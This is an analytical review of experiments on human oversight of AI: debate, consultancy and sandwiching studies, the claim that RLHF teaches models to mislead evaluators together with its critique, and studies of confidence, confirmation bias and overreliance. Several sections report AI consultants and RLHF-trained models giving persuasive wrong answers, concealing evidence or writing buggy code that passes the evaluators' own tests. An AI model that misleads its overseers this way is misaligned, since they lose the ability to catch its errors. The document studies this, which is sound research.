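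*An overseer approves because approval is expected.* Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean treating a claim as true for some purpose without believing it. In this sense, the word refers to the overseer's state of mind, not her act of approving. In an example Norby borrows from Robert Stalnaker, a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, and you carry on the conversation as if the tooth were gold, although you know it isn't. An overseer may similarly treat an output as right, and approve it, because her manager wants it shipped. On the view that belief is what she sincerely asserts, she doesn't believe the output is right. Someone who identifies belief with dispositions to act can agree, provided they consider whether she would rely on the output in her own work, and not only whether she approved it.

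How much her approval reveals about her confidence depends on her threshold. If L = 9 and M = 1, but every rejection also leads to an awkward conversation that she counts as a loss of 8, then L becomes 1, M becomes 9, and her threshold falls from 90% to 10%. Approving an output to which she gives 30% is then coherent by her own stakes, even though 30% is far below the threshold her employer's stakes would set. A developer who knows only the official stakes would infer from the approval that she was at least 90% sure. Letting her reject outputs anonymously would remove much of the loss from the awkward conversation. If she then accepted fewer outputs while her stated probabilities stayed the same, pressure to approve would be the likely reason for the gap between her stated probabilities and her decisions.

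## Debate judges: reported certainty and verdicts

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, a judge's last stated probability served as her verdict, so the two could not conflict. Her only other decision was when to end the debate.

### Stopping as a sign of certainty

The participants were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its student debating team, who served both as experts and as judges. In some sessions GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human experts. A judge's score was

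score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. The first term is a proper scoring rule, and the second charges her for time. A judge who states 50% and stops at once scores −1. The scores counted only towards a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour whatever the score, so a judge who cared nothing for her rank had no reason to report carefully or to hurry.

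| Session | Number | Correct verdicts | Mean rounds | Bits gained per round | Mean score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy, human expert | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

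"Bits gained" is the average increase per round in log₂ of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The difference between 84% and 74% is narrowly statistically significant (p = .04).

In the last three rows, judges named the right answer at least 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and ending the debate there. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of the shortfall. Removing it brings the scores to roughly −1, which is still no better than reporting 50%. Confident errors account for the rest. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6, which cancels the advantage over a 50% report from nearly six correct answers at 99%.

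Even in human debates, judges were overconfident when they reported high confidence. Verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were correct 88% of the time, only slightly better than the 84% for all verdicts. Flaws in the answer key may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' own ratings of the questions that even a perfect judge would have matched the key only about 92.5% of the time. When judges reported less than 90% confidence, they were underconfident.

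It is tempting to treat stopping as a plain sign of certainty, but the charge per round makes it a sign of something narrower. A judge who stops at probability p expects a score of −H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is her remaining uncertainty in bits. She should ask for another round only if she expects it to reduce that uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits. Take a judge at 80%, whose remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Suppose she thinks the next round will either raise her to 90% (three chances in four) or drop her to 50% (one in four). Her expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.60 bits, so the round is worth 0.12 and she should continue. If she expects only to drift to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, the round is worth 0.01 and she should stop. She states 80% in both cases. Only above about 99.4% is there so little uncertainty left that she should stop whatever she expects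 to hear.

A judge's decision to stop shows how much she expects to learn from another round, and judges seem to have predicted this poorly. In human debate, a round gave them 0.09 bits of information on average, nearly twice the scoring penalty for a round, but they stopped after an average of 2.7 rounds. In human consultancy, they continued for 4.0 rounds even though each gave them only a fifth of the penalty on average. These gains are averaged over all rounds, and the last round may well be worth less than the first. But Michael and colleagues found the same problem when they reviewed the mistaken verdicts individually. In 25% of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, she had stopped immediately after changing sides, treating her new opinion as settled before anyone could challenge it, even though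 she had just found her previous one wrong.

These percentages come from only about 24 mistaken debates, so 25% is six debates and 8% is two. Michael and colleagues also classified only the mistakes. Judging how risky it is to stop early would also require knowing how many judges stopped after one round and were right. They propose making the judge wait for one more round after the first, and again after any change of sides, which is easy enough to try anyway.

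Listening for longer did not protect judges from a single dishonest expert. Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants argued for. In about half of the consultancies where the judge erred, the consultant hid the decisive passage and the judge failed to draw it out. GPT-4 deceived judges much less often. They rejected 87% of its wrong answers, but accepted only 74% of its right ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can reject an answer once they catch a clumsy lie, but may keep suspecting a lie when they haven't caught one.

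The probabilities that judges stated before their final one should also be read with some caution. Only the final probability affected the score, and the debaters could see each one as it came in. A judge who wanted better evidence from one side could understate her confidence in that side without affecting the score. The calibration curves, which show the underconfidence below 90%, pool the probabilities from every turn.

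### Confidence that rises without accuracy

The judges at New York University began with almost no opinion about the stories, and in 91% of debates their opening probability was between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who had already made up their minds, so they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In each session, a judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds with either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single GPT-4o consultant. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

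Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final confidence ratings differed more sharply, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the ratings after consultancy were worse than no information, and those after debate were only a little better.

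The scale may explain part of this. Rahman and colleagues class ratings from 0 to 40 as low confidence, and a judge who chose 30 probably meant "not very sure", not that her verdict was more likely wrong than right. If the researchers treated such ratings as probabilities, the Brier scores would be worse than scores based on the judges' actual beliefs. Both protocols used the same scale, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

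Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's confidence moved towards the correct answer. After debate, it moved by about 15 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. After consultancy, it moved 7 points towards the correct answer among sceptics, which could be chance, and 13 points away from it among people with mainstream views. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy, twice as much as after debate.

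Judges gave a verdict both before and after the consultant's argument, so this experiment also yields a switch rate. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched to the consultant's answer about 60% of the time. In these cases, judges who had started wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time, while judges who had started right abandoned their answer 51% of the time, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent.

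Across all consultancies, in which a judge hears from one AI, judges who were confident in a correct first answer were only somewhat less likely to abandon it. They gave up 41% of the correct first answers they had rated at 40 or below, and 27% of those they had rated at 70 or above. In debates, the corresponding figures were 12% and 13%.

A larger experiment from October 2026 found a similar rise in confidence after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed the decisions of 507 people recruited online, each of whom read one debate or took part in one consultancy. The AI expert was Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few laypeople follow closely, and each offered a true and a false statement. For example, one true statement was that the United States held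 back an existing market in the 1970s by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false alternative was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 | 19 | 4 |
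| Consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 | 16 | 18 |

Judges gained more confidence from the consultant than from the debate, even though only the debate improved their answers. This is evidence against treating an overseer's growing confidence as a sign that oversight is working. A one-sided argument leaves fewer unresolved questions than a two-sided one, whether or not it is correct.

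The table is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy at reaching the truth. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Discussion with other people had a similar effect on confidence in one subgroup. After the debate, some judges joined a short online chat with other human judges. Among the 50 chat participants who had started with a false belief about the general topic, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the chat, while accuracy stayed at 48%.

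### Keeping the confident verdicts

Judges' confidence can be too high on average and still be useful if they are right more often when they are more confident. A developer could then keep only the verdicts above some confidence threshold.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story questions as Michael and colleagues, but with AI debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times, and a second model picked the most persuasive draft. Human judges answered by choosing a confidence between 5% and 95%. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In debates where the judge only read a finished transcript, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. The less confident verdicts must have been right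 about 77% of the time.

These judges were underconfident, unlike the judges in New York at the top of their scale. One reason may be that Khan and colleagues' scale ended at 95%, so nobody could be wrong at 99% confidence, which a logarithmic score penalizes heavily. Khan and colleagues also selected their judges, keeping the 21 of 30 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. Those 21 then had five weeks of practice batches before the test.

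Carro and colleagues had no such training phase, but confidence still helped identify correct verdicts. They pooled the verdicts that about 220 judges gave straight after reading a debate, whether or not the judges later discussed it with others. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75% of those at 85 or above. Only 27.6% of the verdicts reached 85, and the rest were right about 56% of the time. Accepting only the verdicts at 85 or above would therefore be much more accurate than accepting them all, but a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

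Researchers can also weight each judge's vote by the judge's confidence. Carro and colleagues tested this on existing data by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining the answers each had given before any discussion. An unweighted majority vote was right in 62.5% of groups. A vote weighted in proportion to confidence was right in 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with human judges.

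That difference is two groups out of 72, 47 correct with weighting and 45 without it. Weighting had the same two-group advantage when Carro and colleagues applied it to the answers judges gave before the debate, so the debate did not make confidence a better weight. If the ratings themselves serve as weights, a lone dissenter in a group of three wins only when her rating exceeds the other two combined, as with 95 against 50 and 40. The average rating was 68, so this can't have happened often. Most of the benefit came from having three judges vote, and confidence-weighting needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

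### Confident judges who were wrong

In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues reported, also in October 2026, confidence was no help. The researchers paid each of the 369 participants $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. Pay did not depend on the seven-point confidence rating, so participants lost no money by exaggerating.

Among the 297 participants who read a debate with one side rewritten, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the raw figures, participants chose the first speaker in 71% of the unaltered debates, 67% of those where the rewriting favoured the first speaker, and 50% of those where it favoured the second. The rewriting seems to have helped the second speaker but not the first, although only 72 people read an unaltered debate.

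Fewer than half of the 107 participants who reported a confidence of 6 or 7 were right. Accuracy didn't differ meaningfully between confident and unconfident judges, but more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the altered argument. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing that side, so a judge with a 58% chance of choosing it at one rating would have about a 62% chance at the next. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval runs from no increase to 42%, the p-value is .048, and this was one of many analyses run in addition to the main test.

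After the verdict, Liu and colleagues also asked participants who had noticed at least some biased arguing to rate how much biased reasoning had affected their decisions, from "not at all" to "extremely". The paper's results include no figures for these answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judges who were swayed knew it.

Such figures would have been hard to interpret in any case. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, a net change of about nine in a hundred, so most judges who answered "not at all" would have been telling the truth. Each participant also read only one version of one debate, so nobody can say which of them would have decided differently without the rewriting.

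Of the judges who read an altered debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly identified the side with the biased arguments. These judges sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, which might mean that spotting manipulation helps people resist it. But judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and a judge who has just rejected one side's case has a reason to call that side biased. This could produce the same difference even if spotting manipulation didn't help anyone resist it.

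Spotting the biased side didn't make judges more accurate either (52% against 51%). This is expected from the design, because the rewriting favoured the true culprit's accuser as often as the other side. A judge who discounts the manipulated argument avoids some errors but also rejects some correct answers.

Many participants also explained their verdicts in writing. Only 13 explanations from altered debates directly mentioned a bias, and eight of those 13 participants had still sided with the manipulated argument.

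### Why confidence helped in one experiment and not the other

| Experiment | Confidence scale | "Highly confident" means | Share of verdicts | All verdicts correct | Confident verdicts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | probability | 95% or more | not reported | 84% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, finished debates | 5% to 95% | 75% or more | 65% | 88% | 94% |
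| Carro and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 85 or more | 28% | 61% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 6 or 7 | 29% | 52% | under 50% |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both experiments recruited ordinary people through the same online platform, gave each person one AI-written debate, and appeared in the same month. The 75% comes from roughly 60 verdicts and the figure below 50% from 107. The gap between them is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

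The difference in rating scales is unlikely to explain the difference in results. A cutoff of 6 out of 7 isn't obviously equivalent to one of 85 out of 100, but each selects a little over a quarter of the judges, so both experiments compare the most certain judges with the rest.

Carro and colleagues accepted only native English speakers, while Liu and colleagues required fluency and had participants living in 35 countries. Jargon and padding might be more persuasive to people reading in a second language. Carro and colleagues also excluded a larger share of their recruits (about 180 of 690, compared with 31 of 400), partly because they removed responses at random to balance judges with true and false starting beliefs. These differences seem unlikely to explain why confidence ratings were useful in one study but not the other.

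Liu and colleagues tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and untested rhetoric would probably have less effect. This selection can't explain the judges' poor overall accuracy, because they were right about 51% of the time in both the altered and unaltered debates.

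The selection could explain why judges who followed the altered side tended to be more confident, since skilful rhetoric may both persuade some judges and make them surer. This doesn't conflict with the other experiment's finding that confident verdicts were more reliable, because the altered side was right half the time. Rhetoric that favours true and false answers equally adds noise to confidence. This can hide a link between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't systematically push confident judges towards the wrong answer.

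The biggest difference between the experiments was the task. A judge who reads about supersonic flight may remember Concorde, and her confidence can rest partly on that memory, but a judge who reads a detective story has no outside knowledge of the case. Such knowledge can't be essential, since confidence was informative in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the stories were also fictional. Their debaters, however, could show the judge verified quotations from a text she had not seen. In the detective debates, both sides argued from the same few facts, and the experimenters had chosen as the false suspect the innocent character whom earlier readers most often thought guilty.

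This last choice may matter a good deal, because people's confidence can follow the popularity of an answer. Carro and colleagues mention this possibility when they explain why they used confidence as a stand-in for expertise. In a hypothetical example, confident judges choose the more popular answer 75% of the time. If the popular answer is right on every question, 75% of their verdicts will be right. If it is wrong on half the questions, only 50% will be right, even though the judges behave the same way.

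Judges' accuracy varied enough between the detective stories for this to happen. They were right 72% of the time on a story about a missing quarterback, 66% on one about a necklace, 51% on one about a trophy and 29% on one about a briefcase. Comparing confident and unconfident judges within each story would test the explanation. If it is right, the confident judges should be correct more often than the unconfident ones on the quarterback story and less often on the briefcase story.

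With only four stories, the results also depend heavily on which ones the experimenters used. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, and they attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, and that debater spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories, the two on which judges did best. Judges may have done better on those stories because of the order or because the stories were easier. The result on confidence could also look quite different with four other mysteries. Carro and colleagues drew on 100 questions across ten topics, so their result depends much less on any one question.

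## Evaluators who approve or reject a single model's answers

Most people who check an AI's work read one model's answer, perhaps question the model about it, and approve or reject it without hearing from an opposing debater. Unlike a consultant with an assigned side, the model gives its own answer, so an overseer who simply agrees with it may do fairly well.

### Confidence gained from a chat assistant

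Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching trial is the oldest of these experiments, and its assistant was far weaker than current models. Besides the timed stories, participants answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person per task for doing too well unaided, so the results cover the other four.

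| Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions, alone | 54% | 57.2% | 6 |
| Exam questions, with assistant | 80% | 75.4% | 12 |
| Timed stories, alone | 38% | 48.6% | 17 |
| Timed stories, with assistant | 75% | 76.8% | 7 |

With the assistant, confidence rose more than accuracy on both tasks, by 26 points versus 18 on the exam questions and by 37 versus 28 on the stories. On the stories, people working alone had been underconfident by about 11 points, and the assistant brought their confidence almost into line with their accuracy. On the exam questions, people went from slightly underconfident to about 5 points overconfident, and their calibration error doubled.

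Bowman and colleagues also combined the four remaining participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities that each person gave to each option. The group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions and 89 of the 100 story questions. Of those answers, 81% and 88% were right, only slightly more than the 78% and 86% for all the group's answers. Multiplying the probabilities probably contributed to this overconfidence. If four people each give the same option 60% and spread the rest evenly over the other three, their combined probability for it exceeds 99%. That would be reasonable if each person had independent evidence, but the participants had all consulted the same assistant and could have picked up the same mistake.

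The trial has no acceptance rate, because participants chose an answer themselves after talking with the assistant as much as they liked. It is also unclear how much they oversaw the assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that people may have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer. If a human and a model know different things, this could make them more accurate together than either is alone, without anyone catching an error. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would also explain the lower accuracy.

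### Approval as a cutoff on confidence

Wen and colleagues asked more directly whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about long stories, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge programs. The Upwork recruits had three minutes and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The evaluators saw outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

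For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human ratings of arguments about such stories and one on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (r = .59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (r = .63).

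| Task and training reward | False acceptance rate, before → after | Share of all evaluations that were mistaken | Change in approval of all outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their approval of all outputs rose by only 6 points while their approval of wrong ones rose by 24, which suggests that they also rejected more correct answers. They had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the programs, approvals and mistakes both rose by about 14 points, which is consistent with evaluators mainly approving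 more wrong programs.

Evaluators spent at least as long checking answers after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the untrained model's. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program was hard to read and passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the mistake in the untrained model's was easy to find.

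Wen and colleagues inferred approval from confidence ratings. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. Someone who chose 75% was therefore counted as approving the program, even if she would have refused to run it on her own computer.

A cutoff like this sets every evaluator's acceptance threshold at 50%, regardless of the losses they would expect from a mistake. It can also make a modest change in confidence look like a large change in behaviour. Suppose that, of every 100 evaluations of wrong answers, 24 move from "unsure" to 75%. The false acceptance rate rises by 24 points, but mean confidence rises by only 6. The actual shifts differed by task. With the stories, evaluators gave more wrong answers the full 100%, so a stricter cutoff would still show an increase. With the programs, the additional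 mistakes were mostly at 75%, so a company that required near-certainty before using a program might see its false acceptance rate rise by much less than the reported 18 points.

The payments are a second reason for caution, and Wen and colleagues themselves point out that they were not a proper scoring rule. For the stories, an evaluation earned $3 if correct and $1.50 otherwise, so evaluators had no financial reason to distinguish 75% from 100%. For the programs, pay did depend on confidence:

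| Reported confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay when 60% sure | Expected pay when 90% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.80 | $8.20 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.20 | $3.80 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

If an evaluator's probability of being right is q, she expects 1 + 8q dollars from reporting 100% and 2 + 2q from reporting 75%. Reporting 100% pays more whenever q exceeds 1/6. Since she can always pick the verdict she considers more likely, q is at least 1/2, so claiming certainty always pays best. An evaluator who was 75% sure and said so gave up half her expected pay ($3.50 instead of $7).

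Evaluators reported 75% anyway, and after training they did so for more of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues conjecture that evaluators knew the problems were hard and didn't like to call any program free of bugs. If so, they rated more sincerely than the payments encouraged them to. The payments also deliberately discouraged "unsure" ratings, so some doubtful evaluators may have approved programs they would otherwise have rated "unsure", which the cutoff counted as rejection. This could have inflated the false acceptance rate both before and after training, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two rates.

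### The dispute over the training

The main challenge to these results concerns what produced the misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site in 2026, examined the code and found that training cut the stories off after about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the stories average about 5,000. They estimate that at least 86% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

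Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training with the general reward, this time with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed around chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but the newer model (or another of their changes) also made some difference. They didn't fix and rerun the training with the task-specific reward or the training for the programs, where they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

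Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that cutting text is common in training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes some real evaluators, but the evaluators in their study had the story, and the original paper presented the training as a standard procedure.

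Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human evaluations, and nothing in their critique suggests that the evaluators' ratings were wrong. The false acceptance rates are still good evidence that careful people with three minutes will approve many persuasive wrong answers, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Wen and colleagues had themselves found that false acceptance rose much less when they rewarded actual correctness. With the stories, though, this was partly because the model's arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection.

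Other work supports the general worry but doesn't settle this dispute. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more frequent in a marketplace test. But a satisfied user hasn't necessarily judged any particular claim to be true. *RLHS* (2025) describes a study, also set in a marketplace, that compared human users' immediate ratings with how well the outcome served them. For a model trained on immediate feedback, the study detected no significant correlation between the two (p = .47), though this doesn't establish that the ratings were useless. For a model trained on feedback that took later consequences into account, the two were significantly correlated.

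### Judging a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after the conversation, and half of them first read arguments the model had written for both sides.

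| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average movement towards the AI's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| The same movement for someone who starts at 50% | to 83% | to 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so equal changes in log-odds move p less as it nears 0% or 100%. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time, up from 55% before the conversation. A participant who accepted all of the AI's answers would have been right 75% of the time.

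Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI but had no statistically significant effect on their overall accuracy. It did improve their accuracy when the AI was wrong, though that comparison wasn't among the planned tests and needs repeating. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the AI was right.

The AI had been wrong on 192 of the questions, one per participant. Participants ended up favouring the right answer on 72 of these, but not on the other 120 (62.5%). The 72 overstate how well people caught errors, because in 20 of those conversations the AI itself switched to supporting the right answer. Questioning exposed the error in 40 conversations, about one in five of the 192, where the participant got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

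The group that caught fewer errors had the better Brier scores. These scores seem to add up the squared errors for both answers, unlike the scale defined earlier, so a constant 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. On the single-answer scale, people who were right 73% of the time could score 0.376 only if they were nearly certain when wrong and hesitant when right. On the two-answer scale, someone who always gave the AI's answer a 75% probability, without reading the conversation, would score 0.375, which is at least as good as the score of the group that read both arguments.

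Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to deference. The people who had only the conversation followed the AI more confidently, and because it was right three times in four, their confidence usually improved their Brier scores. With an AI that was wrong more often, the same deference would have made their scores worse. The better Brier score here therefore does not show that they detected errors better, and a developer who chose between the two procedures on that score would pick the one in which people approved more mistakes.

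Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the participant gave it a probability above 50%. This experiment has the same limitation as that of Wen and colleagues, because the stated probability also served as the decision. Participants separately rated how sure they were, from "I'm just guessing" to "I'm certain", but this rating was also a statement rather than an action.

Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference to their accuracy, probabilities or calibration. But the bonus depended on whether another AI, imitating the participant's way of asking questions, would improve its own accuracy by at least 10 points, and nobody earned it. We can learn little from such a remote incentive about what would happen if experimenters paid people for accurate probabilities.

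The second experiment gave overseers far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, and the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time. Another ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer scored 73%.

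Participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research did give them some information about whether the answer was right. In a second wave of the experiment, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a participant might confirm one true claim in a long explanation and become more confident in its false conclusion.

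That is plausible, but the questions were hard, and whatever people believed beforehand, the web pages they found may have pointed towards the wrong answer. The ten people who never saw the AI's answers offer a partial test, though ten is very few. If they too leaned towards the wrong option on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, misleading sources would be the better explanation. Otherwise, the case for confirmation bias would be stronger.

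### Verdicts without a probability

A researcher can avoid the cutoff by recording the verdict itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in AI-written sentences and labeled each sentence "accurate", "inaccurate" or with one of several other labels. Some raters worked alone and others saw parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

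| What the rater saw | Rater accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Rater accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly lower than with nothing |

Showing raters the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning helped most when the fact-checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Showing only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. After the same pool of raters became better at the task, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest version of the output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than working alone. Results from testing an oversight tool on beginners may therefore be wrong for experienced staff.

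Approve and reject labels record decisions that raters actually made, so they are better evidence about acceptance than confidence ratings converted into decisions with a cutoff. But without a stated probability alongside each label, we can't tell whether a rater who approved a false sentence believed it or only thought it was good enough.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected both an answer and a confidence rating from more than 420 people. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed people its two likeliest answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. Their evidence is weaker than the fact-checking study's, because people did not get worse on the questions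 the model got wrong. Only 28% of unaided answers on this set were right, so many people would have missed those questions anyway.

Xu and colleagues used the confidence ratings to test rules that kept either the person's answer or the AI's, depending on how confident each was. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone, and the study was much too small to detect a difference of that size. The rules they tried kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions. Here too, a formula decided which answer to accept. Because the raters never made that choice themselves, their ratings can't show whether they would have trusted their own answer or the AI's.

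It appears easier to make overseers more confident than to make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and were more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved may justify adopting such an interface, as long as the added confidence doesn't lead anyone to drop other checks.

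## Following the advice of an AI rated unreliable

Most of the evaluators who judged a single model's answers had no particular reason to distrust it. Jones and colleagues gave some participants a strong reason by having the AI repeatedly argue for the wrong answer. They then measured what people thought of the AI and whether they still followed its advice.

### Advisers with good and bad records

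Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students answered about 49% of the questions correctly unaided. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

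In the first four conversations, the adviser established its record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. These conversations covered questions that the participant had answered with great confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

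The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
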